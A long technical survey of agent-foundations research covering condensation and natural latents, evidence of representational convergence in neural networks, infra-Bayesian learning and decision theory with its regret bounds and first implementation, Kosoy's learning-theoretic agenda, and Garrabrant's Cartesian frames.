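Ordinary compression makes a file as short as possible, but a reader usually has to unpack the whole file to find one fact. Condensation, which Eisenstat published in 2025, aims to make answers easy to look up. In *Condensation*, Demski explains the idea using the analogy of an information desk. Visitors bring one or more questions from a known list, and clerks answer them from notebooks. Each notebook has tags that show which questions it helps to answer. A clerk must fetch every notebook with a tag matching any of the visitor's questions, and the aim is to keep the total amount of text fetched small.

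This rewards good concepts. Suppose some questions are about fluid mechanics and others are about population dynamics. Both subjects use differential equations, so the library should have one notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects. If each subject's notebook had its own copy of that material, a clerk with a question on each subject would have to carry the material twice.

In the mathematical version, the questions become given variables X₁, …, Xₙ and the notebooks become latent variables. There is one latent Y_A for each set *A* of given variables, though most of them may be empty. The latents whose sets include *i* must together be enough to reconstruct Xᵢ. The cost of asking about a set *S* of variables is the *conditioned score*:

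$$\sum_{A \cap S \neq \varnothing} H(Y_A \mid Y_B \text{ for all } B \supsetneq A) \;\ge\; H(X_S)$$

The sum covers every latent that contributes to anything in *S*. Each latent counts only for the information it adds to the more general latents above it, because a clerk who fetches the notebook on fluid mechanics always has the one on differential equations too. The right-hand side, the entropy of the answers, is the shortest average length any code could achieve. In a perfect condensation, the score equals this minimum for every set of questions at once.

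*Elementary condensation* gives a small example. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two words from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". This makes four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. Storing each word separately takes two bits per word, so answering a question about the first two words means reading four bits, although their joint entropy is only three, because the topic is stored with both. If one latent shared by all three words stores the topic, and each word has its own latent for the remaining bit, the number of bits read for any question equals the joint entropy of the words it covers. If only the second and third words share the topic latent, the first word's own latent must also store the topic, so any question about the first word and either of the others again reads the topic twice.

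Eisenstat's agreement theorem compares two such arrangements of the same variables. If both are perfect, then for any set *A*, the latents at *A* and above it in one arrangement determine those at *A* and above it in the other. An approximate version limits the remaining uncertainty when the scores are close to perfect. It allows for one agent placing information at a particular level and another placing it nearby.

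Perfect condensation is a strict requirement because each given variable must determine every latent that contributes to it. A single coin flip, for example, doesn't determine the coin's bias. In *Research directions in condensation*, a 2026 survey of open problems, Eisenstat works with "almost perfect" condensation, in which a latent only has to be recoverable from enough of the variables it contributes to. In one of his examples, each observation is the sum of the rolls of two particular dice from a bag of biased dice. If each die appears in enough observations, and no two dice appear in nearly the same observations, the biases form an almost perfect condensation.

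How much the agents agree depends on how well their concepts are separated. If the sets of variables that the latents contribute to are different enough, each latent of one agent should correspond to one latent of the other. Otherwise, each latent of one agent depends on a small group of the other's. Eisenstat illustrates the second case with a random walk, a path made of random steps. Two agents can each describe the path by its position at a few well-spaced times, then at times in between, and so on. If they choose different times, their latents will not match one to one, but a few positions from one description will nearly determine each position in the other.

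Pictures may have the same problem. A tree and one of its branches are separate concepts, but a view that leaves out the branch also leaves out part of the tree. This hardly matters if the tree is much larger than the branch, but the present conditions are too strict when the two are similar in size. For such data, "the same concepts" may have to mean that agents can translate between their vocabularies, rather than that the vocabularies match word for word.

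### What the two theories assume and conclude

Both theories start from variables that the agents already share, but they require different things of the latents.

| | Natural latents | Condensation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed in advance | Observables, their division into parts, and their joint probabilities | Given variables and their joint probabilities |
| What the latents must explain | Only the dependence between the parts | Every given variable in full, including details it shares with no other |
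| Conditions on the agents | Alice's latent must be natural, but Bob's only has to mediate | Both agents' latents must have near-minimal scores for every set of questions |
| Conclusion | Bob's latent determines Alice's | At and above each level, each agent's latents determine the other's |

In the example with three words, the topic is a natural latent because any word reveals it and the words are independent given the topic. The natural latent leaves out the bits that distinguish "cat" from "dog", because no two words share them, whereas condensation puts them at the bottom of the hierarchy. Condensation can also represent concepts at several levels, for instance if the words came in pairs with subtopics of their own. However, the theorem about natural latents assumes less about the second agent. Alice's guarantee holds even if Bob's latents are full of useless detail, while the agreement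 theorem for condensation requires both agents to have organised their information well.

In March 2026, researchers proved the first mathematical results connecting the theories. Filing any natural latent under all the parts, and each part under itself, yields a condensation. The error bound doubles because mediation and redundancy each contribute to it. Conversely, for any group of variables, the latents of a good condensation that contribute to more than one of them together mediate between the variables. This collection is redundant only in a weaker sense, since recovering it may take all but one of the variables. It is a full natural latent if the variables share almost nothing at lower levels. Agreement between two natural latents is then a special case of agreement between condensations.

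These results support Demski's opinion that condensation extends Wentworth's work, and they are the kind of translation a shared paradigm needs. They are weaker evidence about the five programs as a whole, because Eisenstat and Wentworth were asking nearly the same question from the start.

### Objections and replies

Three AI safety researchers reviewed natural abstractions at length in 2023. They considered the subject important and wrote out full proofs of the telephone theorem and one other result that Wentworth had only sketched. But they thought his theory was much less complete than he had suggested when he described its core as "80% nailed down".

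One objection was that the theory ignores how a mind encodes its concepts. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though their output contains all the information about the input in the information-theoretic sense. Bob's latent could therefore determine Alice's without giving Bob any practical way to work out hers. Wentworth agreed, and said that encoding had been his main concern for the past month. The 2025 theorem doesn't solve the problem, since it too measures only uncertainty. Condensation has the same gap, because the clerks at Demski's information desk can do any amount of computation without penalty.

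The reviewers also showed that redundancy depends on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of a fixed point. Their positions share information about which side that is. Physicists could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and those two variables share no information. Wentworth replied that physical locality gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, since ordinary senses don't mix the states of distant places. One reviewer was not convinced, because the centre of mass depends on every particle and is still a reasonable variable. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell made agreement about the division an explicit assumption. This makes the theorem correct as stated, but it doesn't settle whether very different minds would divide the world in the same way, which was a large part of the original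 hypothesis.

Another complaint was that the early theorems applied only at infinite distances. A gear's rotation matters to someone nearby, but noise erases its effects well before they reach another galaxy, and most useful concepts are local in the same way. Wentworth agreed with this as well, and later said that the finite case had been harder than he expected. The error bounds for natural latents answer this objection, but the reviewers' point that no theorem showed the summaries to be short remains unanswered. Wentworth conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited" when he called the claim basically proven.

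A reader of the review asked how numbers fit into the theory. A rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor are three things, but nobody could learn that from the rug alone. One might find "three" by comparing many groups of three objects, but the groups need not have anything else in common. Another reader thought that a theory of what all minds learn should cover learning in more detail, including how much data and computation each concept requires.

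Later critics questioned whether universal concepts exist at all. *Abstractions are not Natural* makes one such argument. In a related discussion, a critic asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis if finding systems that clearly use different abstractions would not. This is a fair objection to vague phrases like "a wide variety" of minds. Wentworth has since given a narrower version, in which he expects convergence among distributed systems produced by local selection pressures. This version is easier to test, though someone would still have to specify which systems it covers.

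Another critic attacked the example of temperature. Deriving thermodynamics from the motion of particles requires a choice about which details to ignore, and that choice depends on the observer. It also requires an extra assumption about the state of the early universe. Physics alone therefore does not determine the concept of temperature. This is a problem for the broad hypothesis but not for the theorems, which assume that the agents already agree on what they observe.

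Demski has raised doubts about condensation. Some data have no good condensation, even approximately. One example is two independent fair coins and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of these variables are independent, so no pair has anything in common to file in a shared notebook, yet any two determine the third. Storing them separately takes three bits, although they contain only two bits of information. Demski also finds the rules for fetching notebooks artificial. If the most general notebook could specify exactly which others to fetch, the library that requires the least retrieval would have a separate compressed answer for each question, and the shared concepts would disappear. Counting storage as well as retrieval might restore them, but nobody has worked out that version.

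### Evidence from neural networks

In 2021 Wentworth planned to simulate physical systems, compute which information mattered at a distance, and check whether trained networks had learned it. He hoped this would lead to a "thermometer" for abstractions, an algorithm that could find them in any environment. The 2023 reviewers noted that there had been no major experiment more than three years after the work began. Wentworth answered that he had run simple checks on networks trained to read handwritten digits, and that he used experiments more to guide his own thinking than to persuade others.

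*Elementary condensation* reports what seems to be the first attempt to compute Eisenstat's score for a language model. The experiment recorded the internal activity of GPT-2 small, or of a smaller network, at the end of each of 50,000 short text passages. Three methods extracted candidate concepts from this activity: sparse autoencoders, which find features that are rarely active; principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation; and random directions, which served as a control.

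On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder achieved 86% of the best possible improvement in score. It did best when its features were active 15% of the time, the true frequency of the planted concepts. It also beat the other methods on the openings of children's stories, where its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a". Principal components did clearly better on a task where the model had to recognise which of 50 words had come up again. The autoencoder used its few features on individual words, while each principal component split the whole list roughly into two groups, which conveyed more information.

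The score therefore reflects how well a set of features fits the data. But the experiment did not test the theory's main claim, that two good condensations agree. The experiment also showed in practice the problem with choosing variables. On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately, probably because the passages had no concepts tied to particular word positions. Dividing the text by grammatical units might have given a different result.

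Much more research has compared networks with one another. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow more capable, even across text and images. Wentworth and Lorell cite this hypothesis as evidence that networks converge. In 2026, several papers disputed what exactly becomes more alike.

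*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) introduced a correction for similarity that arises just from the size of the networks and from searching many layers for the best match. After the correction, larger networks still agreed more about which inputs are close neighbours, but most of the growth in a common measure of overall similarity disappeared. The paper proposed that only these local relationships converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that the large-scale pattern of relationships among inputs also converges, and that convergence weakens at every scale when the test requires closer agreement about actual distances. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), these findings conflict because the criteria differ in strictness, and the correction itself can remove signs of overall convergence, so the question is still open.

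For Wentworth's purposes, agreement about relationships may be enough, since a translation between concepts doesn't have to preserve distances. But two networks can share a representation without both using it as a concept. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models can have similar representations and still disagree in their reasoning, possibly because they don't act on some of the task-relevant information they share. None of these comparisons measured mediation or redundancy. A direct test would be to take two networks that make the same predictions, look for a natural latent in one, and check whether it can be computed from the other.

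## Infra-Bayesianism and the learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to repair the standard model of rationality under non-realizability, when a learner's picture of the world is bound to be incomplete. It addresses how well such a learner can do, whereas work on natural abstractions addresses which concepts a learner will form.

### How a Bayesian learner loses what it had right

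In *Embedded Agency*, the learner watching a fair coin had no good hypothesis available. In a 2022 podcast interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy described a more troubling case, in which a learner understands part of the world correctly but loses that understanding because it has the rest wrong.

Suppose a learner watches an endless sequence of bits and has two hypotheses. On the first, even-numbered bits are 0 nine times in ten, and odd-numbered bits are 1 one time in ten. On the second, every bit is a fair coin toss. In fact, the even bits are 0 nine times in ten and the odd bits are always 1. The first hypothesis is right about the even bits, but each odd bit divides its odds by five, while each even bit multiplies them by only about 1.4 in the long run. The learner soon becomes almost certain that every bit is a fair coin toss, and so predicts the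 even bits worse than it could have.

Adding a third hypothesis that predicts the odd bits better would fix this case but not the general problem, because every Bayesian hypothesis must assign probabilities to all the bits. If the source of the odd bits is too complex for the learner to compute, all its hypotheses about them will be wrong. The learner may then favor a hypothesis that is also wrong about the even bits because it is slightly less wrong about the odd ones. Kosoy told Filan in an earlier interview that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". They give this belief probability one because they can only work with hypotheses they can compute, but the belief is false of any world that contains the agent and others like it.

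### Credal sets and the maximin rule

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can restrict the even bits without restricting the odd bits. In the simplest version of the theory, each hypothesis is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it includes its boundary. For a single event, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. The hypothesis that the even bits are all 0 is the set of every distribution in which they are certain to be 0, however the odd bits are distributed. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the odd bits, which means that it assigns them no probabilities.

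The value of a quantity *f* under a credal set Ψ is its worst-case expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f]$$

With the interval from 0.3 to 0.45, a bet that pays $1 if the event happens is worth 30 cents, and a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't is worth 55 cents. The agent follows the maximin rule and picks the policy whose worst-case expectation is highest. Kosoy and Appel call the imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution "Murphy".

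The agent also has an ordinary prior over its hypotheses. It evaluates a policy by finding the worst case under each hypothesis and averaging these, weighted by the prior. So it uses Bayesian reasoning about which credal set is right and assumes the worst only about what each set leaves open. If the true world lies inside one of the sets, the agent should be able to learn this and use it, even though it never learns which world is the true one.

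### Why updating needs an offset

Economists and decision theorists used credal sets long before 2020, but updating them on new evidence poses a problem for a learning agent. If the agent takes the obvious approach and updates each distribution in the set by Bayes' law, it can abandon a plan it had good reason to make.

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the 2020 post by Diffractor (Appel's forum name) and Vanessa that founded the program, gives an example. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, but when the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in. When the coin lands tails, saying "tails" never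 earns less than saying "heads". Leaving aside plans that involve randomness, this leaves two worth comparing, which differ only in what the agent says when the coin lands heads.

| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent should plan to say "tails" every time. Suppose the coin then lands heads. If the agent simply updates each environment on this result, "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" earns 0 and 1. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

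The trouble is that the agent has forgotten what it stood to gain if the coin had landed tails, and that amount differs between the environments. Kosoy and Appel therefore replaced each probability distribution with an a-measure (short for "affine measure"). This is a distribution μ with a weight λ and an offset *b*, and it values *f* at

$$a(f) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and the agent judges a policy by the a-measure that gives it the lowest value. When the agent observes an event, each a-measure changes as follows:

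$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; (\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g])$$

Here *L* is 1 for histories in which the event happens and 0 for all others, so μ*L* keeps only the part of μ that fits the observation. The function *g* gives the reward the agent's plan would have earned in each history. The rule moves the expected reward from the branches that didn't happen into the offset.

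In the example, both environments start with a weight of 1 and an offset of 0. After heads, half the probability remains in each. The offset becomes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is now worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, for a worst case of 0.25. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, for a worst case of 0.5. These are the numbers in the table, so the agent sticks to its plan.

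The same thing happens in general. If the agent uses *f* for what it earns from now on, the updated a-measure gives it the value

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[L f] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g] + b = a(Lf + (1-L)g)$$

The right-hand side is the value of the whole plan under the original a-measure, with *f* in the branch that happened and *g* in the others. Each a-measure gives the plan the same value as before, so the worst case stays the same. A final step shifts and rescales the values so that a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. In the example, this means subtracting 0.25 and doubling, which makes "heads" worth 0 and "tails" worth 0.5 without changing their order.

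Under this rule, what the agent should believe after an observation depends on what it wants and on what it would have done had it observed something else. Suppose the agent would have foolishly said "heads" if the coin had landed tails. The offsets would then be 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS, and after seeing heads the agent would do better to say "heads". When the infradistribution contains only one a-measure, the rule reduces to Bayes' law, which doesn't depend on the agent's goals or on what it would have done otherwise.

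### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects, recommends taking both boxes, since the choice cannot change what is in them. Yet agents who take only the opaque box end up with far more money.

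An agent smaller than its predictor cannot model how the prediction is made, so it has Knightian uncertainty about what the predictor expects. This uncertainty alone doesn't lead the agent to take one box. If the opaque box may be full or empty whatever the agent does, the worst case is nothing for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. Kosoy and Appel's solution, the "Nirvana trick", was to assume that the agent receives infinite reward if it ever proves the predictor wrong. The agent will never observe anything that contradicts this assumption, because the predictor is never wrong. But a wrong prediction can no longer be the worst case. The worst case is now a full box and $1 million if the agent takes one box, and an empty box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes one.

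Infinite reward looks like a hack, and Kosoy told Filan it started as one. A later version gets the same effect more naturally. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, part of an introductory sequence by Brittany Gelb, uses measures whose total may be less than one and treats the missing probability as the probability of a contradiction. If the agent acts against the prediction, all the probability is missing. The calculation uses losses instead of rewards, so Murphy picks the largest expected loss, and a contradiction adds no loss. If receiving $1 million is a loss of 0 and receiving $1,000 is a loss of 1, one-boxing has an expected loss of 0 and two-boxing has an expected loss of 1. An agent that plays the game repeatedly and has this model among its hypotheses can have low regret only if it learns to take one box.

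Evidential decision theory, which picks the action that would be the best news, also takes one box, but it fails in a puzzle called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost its owner $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner's response sends a letter demanding $1,000, but only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't. Evidential decision theory pays, because an owner who receives the letter and pays has no termites. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, and does better on average. Owners who would pay receive the letter 99% of the time and lose an average of $10,990, compared with $10,000 for those who would refuse.

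Both older theories fail at counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average, but an agent that sees heads and then ignores the tails case will keep its $100. The infra-Bayesian agent pays because its offset still includes what the policy would have earned after tails.

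The method works only if outcomes don't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising, a condition called pseudocausality. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone on seeing it full. Even if the agent plans to do that, Murphy can pick a predictor that expects the opposite and leaves the box empty. The agent never sees a full box, so its behavior never contradicts the prediction. The method works again if there is a small chance that the box is full regardless of the prediction, or if the agent sometimes acts at random. Kosoy has called the second remedy a little hacky, though learning algorithms often need some randomness anyway to explore.

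### What the regret bounds guarantee

A decision rule is of little use to a learner that cannot find out which of its hypotheses hold. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the most general results so far on how quickly a learner can do this. In each round, the learner picks an action, receives an observation, and computes a reward between 0 and 1. A model assigns each action a credal set of distributions over observations. Nature may pick any distribution from that set, and its choice may change each round and depend on everything the learner has done.

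Regret needs a benchmark, and the usual one in adversarial settings is the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy reject it because in some environments of this kind regret against it must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. They use the maximin value instead, which is the most reward per round that any action guarantees under the model. Write *f*ᴹ(*a*) for the worst-case expected reward of action *a* under model *M*. The regret over *T* rounds is then

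$$\max_{\theta \models M} \Big( T \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t, o_t)\Big] \Big)$$

where the outer maximum covers every environment θ that stays within *M*'s credal sets.

Several models can be true at once, and a learner with low regret on all of them does at least about as well as the best result that any true model guarantees. Suppose one road to work never takes more than an hour and another never takes more than forty minutes. A learner with both facts among its models will eventually average about forty minutes or less, even if it never learns what causes the traffic. It may do better still if the environment is not adversarial.

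The proof adapts the decision-estimation coefficient, which earlier researchers introduced for models that give a single distribution per action. Roughly, the coefficient measures how much reward a learner could lose if the true model is one that its actions would barely distinguish from its current beliefs. With credal sets, this comparison has to be one-sided, because a large set can reproduce the behavior of a smaller set inside it, but not vice versa. The learner forecasts with an algorithm modeled on a prediction market. The resulting upper and lower bounds on regret do not meet, but they are close enough to determine which classes of models allow regret to grow no faster than *T* raised to some power below 1.

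For a standard problem with *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes of length *H*, Appel and Kosoy reduced the regret bound from about H²(SAT²)^(1/3) to about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The new bound grows faster with the number of states but more slowly with the number of episodes. Cutting the average regret per episode to a tenth takes a thousand times as many episodes under the old bound and a hundred times as many under the new one. For a robust version of linear bandits, where the learner repeatedly picks among options whose payoffs follow a linear rule, the bound's dependence on the dimension *Z* of the model class falls from Z² to Z.

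These bounds cover how much experience a learner needs but not how much computation. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can match it. Their framework also uses plain credal sets, so the guarantees do not depend on offsets or on the new update rule.

### The first working agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues reported the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026). An infradistribution usually has infinitely many members, but only its corner points can determine a worst case, and the update never creates new corners. The program therefore stores a short list of a-measures. In each round, it computes the worst-case value of every policy on a grid, follows the one with the highest value, and updates the list.

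Aryal and colleagues first checked that their agent, given a single a-measure, behaved exactly like a Bayesian one in four bandit problems, each a choice between two arms that pay out at random. In the next test, the first arm's chance of paying was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8, and either could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4 per round. Its regret was at most 0.3 per round, reached when the first arm's chance was 0.7 and the second's was 0.4. A Bayesian agent whose prior favoured the first arm could have a regret of 0.5 per round. This is a weak comparison, because each Bayesian prior was concentrated on a single corner of the allowed region. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

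They also ran a version of Newcomb's problem with boxes of $1 and $10 and a predictor of varying accuracy. One-boxing pays better once the accuracy exceeds 55%, and the agent switched to it at that threshold. The agent already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Any agent that compared whole policies using the same information would have done equally well.

The most informative test was a "trap bandit". One arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, pulling the better arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether its world was risky, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability that it was. In the results below, "greedy" means that the agent always takes the action that currently looks best, and regret is measured against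 the best policy for an agent that knows the true world.

| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Bayesian agents that used Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acting on it, did only slightly better than the greedy one when their prior was badly wrong. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided that disaster without needing a good prior. But in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about a hundred times the greedy Bayesian's. Each pull of the worse arm there adds an average of 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such pulls. The agent also couldn't learn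 to stop pulling the worse arm, because that arm gives the same rewards in safe and risky worlds, so pulling it provides no evidence about the trap.

The program handles only finitely many outcomes, small sets of hypotheses, and problems without states, in which an action never changes the situation the agent faces next. Aryal and colleagues also note that their regret bounds still grow linearly with time. This is partly due to the benchmark, since the agent that always pulled the second arm would have no regret if measured against Appel and Kosoy's maximin value.

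### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Everything so far assumes an agent that, like AIXI, has fixed channels for actions and observations. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel tried to remove this assumption with infra-Bayesian physicalism.

An agent like AIXI has to state its hypotheses in terms of its own observations. To use the laws of physics as a hypothesis, it must add "bridge rules" that translate from particles or fields to, say, the pixels of its camera, and these rules are enormously complicated. A preference for simple hypotheses can then mislead the agent. If someone throws a towel over the camera, the agent sees "all pixels are black", which is a very simple event in its terms. Supposing that the laws of physics change whenever this happens therefore adds little complexity to a hypothesis. A physicist would dismiss the idea because nothing in physics singles out that camera.

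A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from outside, as a joint belief about its physical state and the outputs of all computer programs. The two can be linked. For example, an agent may not know what number a calculation will give, but it knows that the same number will appear on the screen. An operation called the bridge transform uses these links to work out which programs the universe is running. If the physical world would look different depending on whether a program outputs 0 or 1, the universe is running that program.

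The agent locates itself in the universe by applying this test to its own source code. A hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if the universe would look different depending on what the agent's code outputs when given a red room as input. The agent therefore needs no bridge rules. The number of copies of the agent also doesn't matter, because the test shows only whether the universe runs the code on that input, not how many times.

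The agent's goals concern which programs are running and what they output. This lets it care about things it never observes, such as the welfare of a distant person, but a simulation of something counts as much as the thing itself. Under the monotonicity principle, the agent can never prefer that a program not run. However finely it describes the universe, a still finer description might reveal more programs, so it can never be sure that a given program is not running. Since it assumes the worst, trying to prevent one is pointless. The goal of reducing suffering therefore can't be stated directly. Kosoy called the principle the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework in 2022, and has since announced a solution that seems satisfactory to her. The original article proved no bounds on the agent's losses, although Kosoy thought its ideas would support some simple ones.

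### The wider agenda

Infra-Bayesianism is one part of Kosoy's research program, the learning-theoretic agenda. People often equate the two, and she wrote *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) partly to correct this. The agenda's goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, in which researchers could prove that a particular AI design is aligned or at least state precise conjectures about it. The agenda starts from AIXI and lists five problems with it.

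One problem with AIXI is that it is uncomputable. A realistic agent needs a prior that favours simple hypotheses and can describe a rich world, yet lets the agent find good plans in reasonable time. Kosoy's ideas for such a prior include languages that build large models out of small parts.

Another problem is the lack of guarantees for particular environments. AIXI does well on average over its prior, but a theory of learning should show that an agent does well in the world it is actually in. Non-realizability, infra-Bayesianism's original target, is only one obstacle to this. Irreversible mistakes are another, since no learner can guarantee low regret if one of two doors leads to permanent misery and nothing indicates which. A third is secrets, such as a password of *n* random bits, which takes only about *n* bits to describe but on the order of 2ⁿ attempts to guess. An environment with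 a short description can therefore still take very long to learn. Even for non-realizability, the agenda includes alternatives to infra-Bayesianism, such as proving that a learner does nearly as well as its closest hypothesis permits.

The third problem is that AIXI can only value its own observations, and the fourth is the privileged position that physicalism tries to remove. The last is how to recognise agents that are not ideal and work out what they want. A naive approach fails because any behaviour maximises some utility function, if only one that rewards exactly that behaviour. Kosoy therefore proposes a measure of agency that rises with how well a system pursues a goal and falls with how contrived that goal is. She would combine this with physicalism in an alignment scheme, now called computational superimitation, in which an AI finds its user among the programs the universe is running,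 infers the user's goals from that program, and pursues them. The scheme is still informal, and she says the case for the agenda does not depend on it.

Four of the five problems closely match gaps that Demski and Garrabrant listed under embedded world-models and robust delegation. But Kosoy states them as problems in learning theory, where a solution would usually be an algorithm with a proven rate of learning.

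### Objections and replies

An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. This answers the objection that an agent that always plans for the worst would seem to have to act as if it were about to have a stroke, which no sensible person does. One hypothesis may put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and an agent that learns it will plan accordingly. The answer works where the agent can learn at little risk. In the trap bandit, the agent could only have found out that the better arm was safe by taking the risk it was avoiding, so it stayed pessimistic and did much worse as a result. How much this matters in practice depends on how often safe experiments are available.

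A second worry is that no real system could carry out the calculations. Kosoy answers that this depends on the prior, just as it does for Bayesians. Infra-Bayesian planning is uncomputable with the prior that AIXI uses, but with simple enough models it may take about as much computation as ordinary planning. Her evidence for the simple case was preliminary in 2022, and the 2025 bounds did not address it. An efficient algorithm exists for a related problem in which the learner plays a game against an opponent, but it requires the learner to see the opponent's moves. Appel and Kosoy consider this unnatural when the "opponent" is the unknown part of the world.

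The third objection is that much of this is old. Philosophers and statisticians such as Isaac Levi and Peter Walley worked out the theory of credal sets decades ago. Control theorists have long studied robust decision processes, in which the agent plans for the worst transition in a set. Kosoy concedes that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published an update rule equivalent to hers, in different mathematical language. She also accepts that an infra-Bayesian agent can be described as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser playing a zero-sum game against Murphy.

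Appel and Kosoy reply that most earlier work on robust control assumed a learner could train in a reliable simulation and that nature would depart from it only by a limited amount. Their learner has to learn from the hostile environment itself. That is a real extension, but the theorems still belong to the theory of robust decision-making, and a researcher in that field could use them without having heard of embedded agency. The program is most distinctive in its treatment of predictors and in physicalism, the two results that Kosoy says she doesn't see how to reproduce with any other approach to non-realizability.

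## Cartesian frames, finite factored sets and factored space models

Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes AIXI's fixed channels by having the agent locate itself in a model of the universe. Scott Garrabrant, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, started instead from the boundary between agent and world. People can draw that boundary in many places, so he looked for mathematics that would relate the different ways of drawing it. This led him to Cartesian frames in 2020, finite factored sets in 2021 and, with five co-authors, factored space models in 2024.

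### Agents as tables of choices

A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each option the agent has, a column for each state the environment could be in, and a possible world in each cell. Formally, a frame over a set of worlds *W* is a triple (*A*, *E*, ·), where *A* is the set of the agent's options, *E* is the set of environments, and *a* · *e* is the world that results from option *a* in environment *e*. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) gives the example of someone choosing whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather:

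| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | dry in the rain | umbrella in the sun |
| **No umbrella** | wet in the rain | no umbrella in the sun |

A Cartesian frame looks like a game theory table without payoffs. The theory covers what an agent could do, not what it wants or what it will actually do.

The slides for a talk by Garrabrant (2020), *Cartesian Frames*, define control through the rows. An agent can ensure a property *S*, represented by the set of worlds that have it, if some row lies entirely inside *S*. It can prevent *S* if some row lies entirely outside. It controls *S* if it can do both:

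$$\mathrm{Ensure}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \exists a \in A\ \forall e \in E,\ a \cdot e \in S\}$$
$$\mathrm{Prevent}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \exists a \in A\ \forall e \in E,\ a \cdot e \notin S\}$$
$$\mathrm{Ctrl}(C) = \mathrm{Ensure}(C) \cap \mathrm{Prevent}(C)$$

The person in the example controls whether they carry an umbrella but not whether it rains. Under this definition, nobody has to decide whether a speaker's "output" is the movement of their mouth or the words they say, because the speaker can bring about both. But the definition is strict enough that adding a third column, in which a meteor destroys the Earth before the person is born, leaves them controlling nothing. Any property they can ensure must then hold in the meteor world, and any property they can prevent must fail there. They can still ensure that if there is no meteor, they carry an umbrella.

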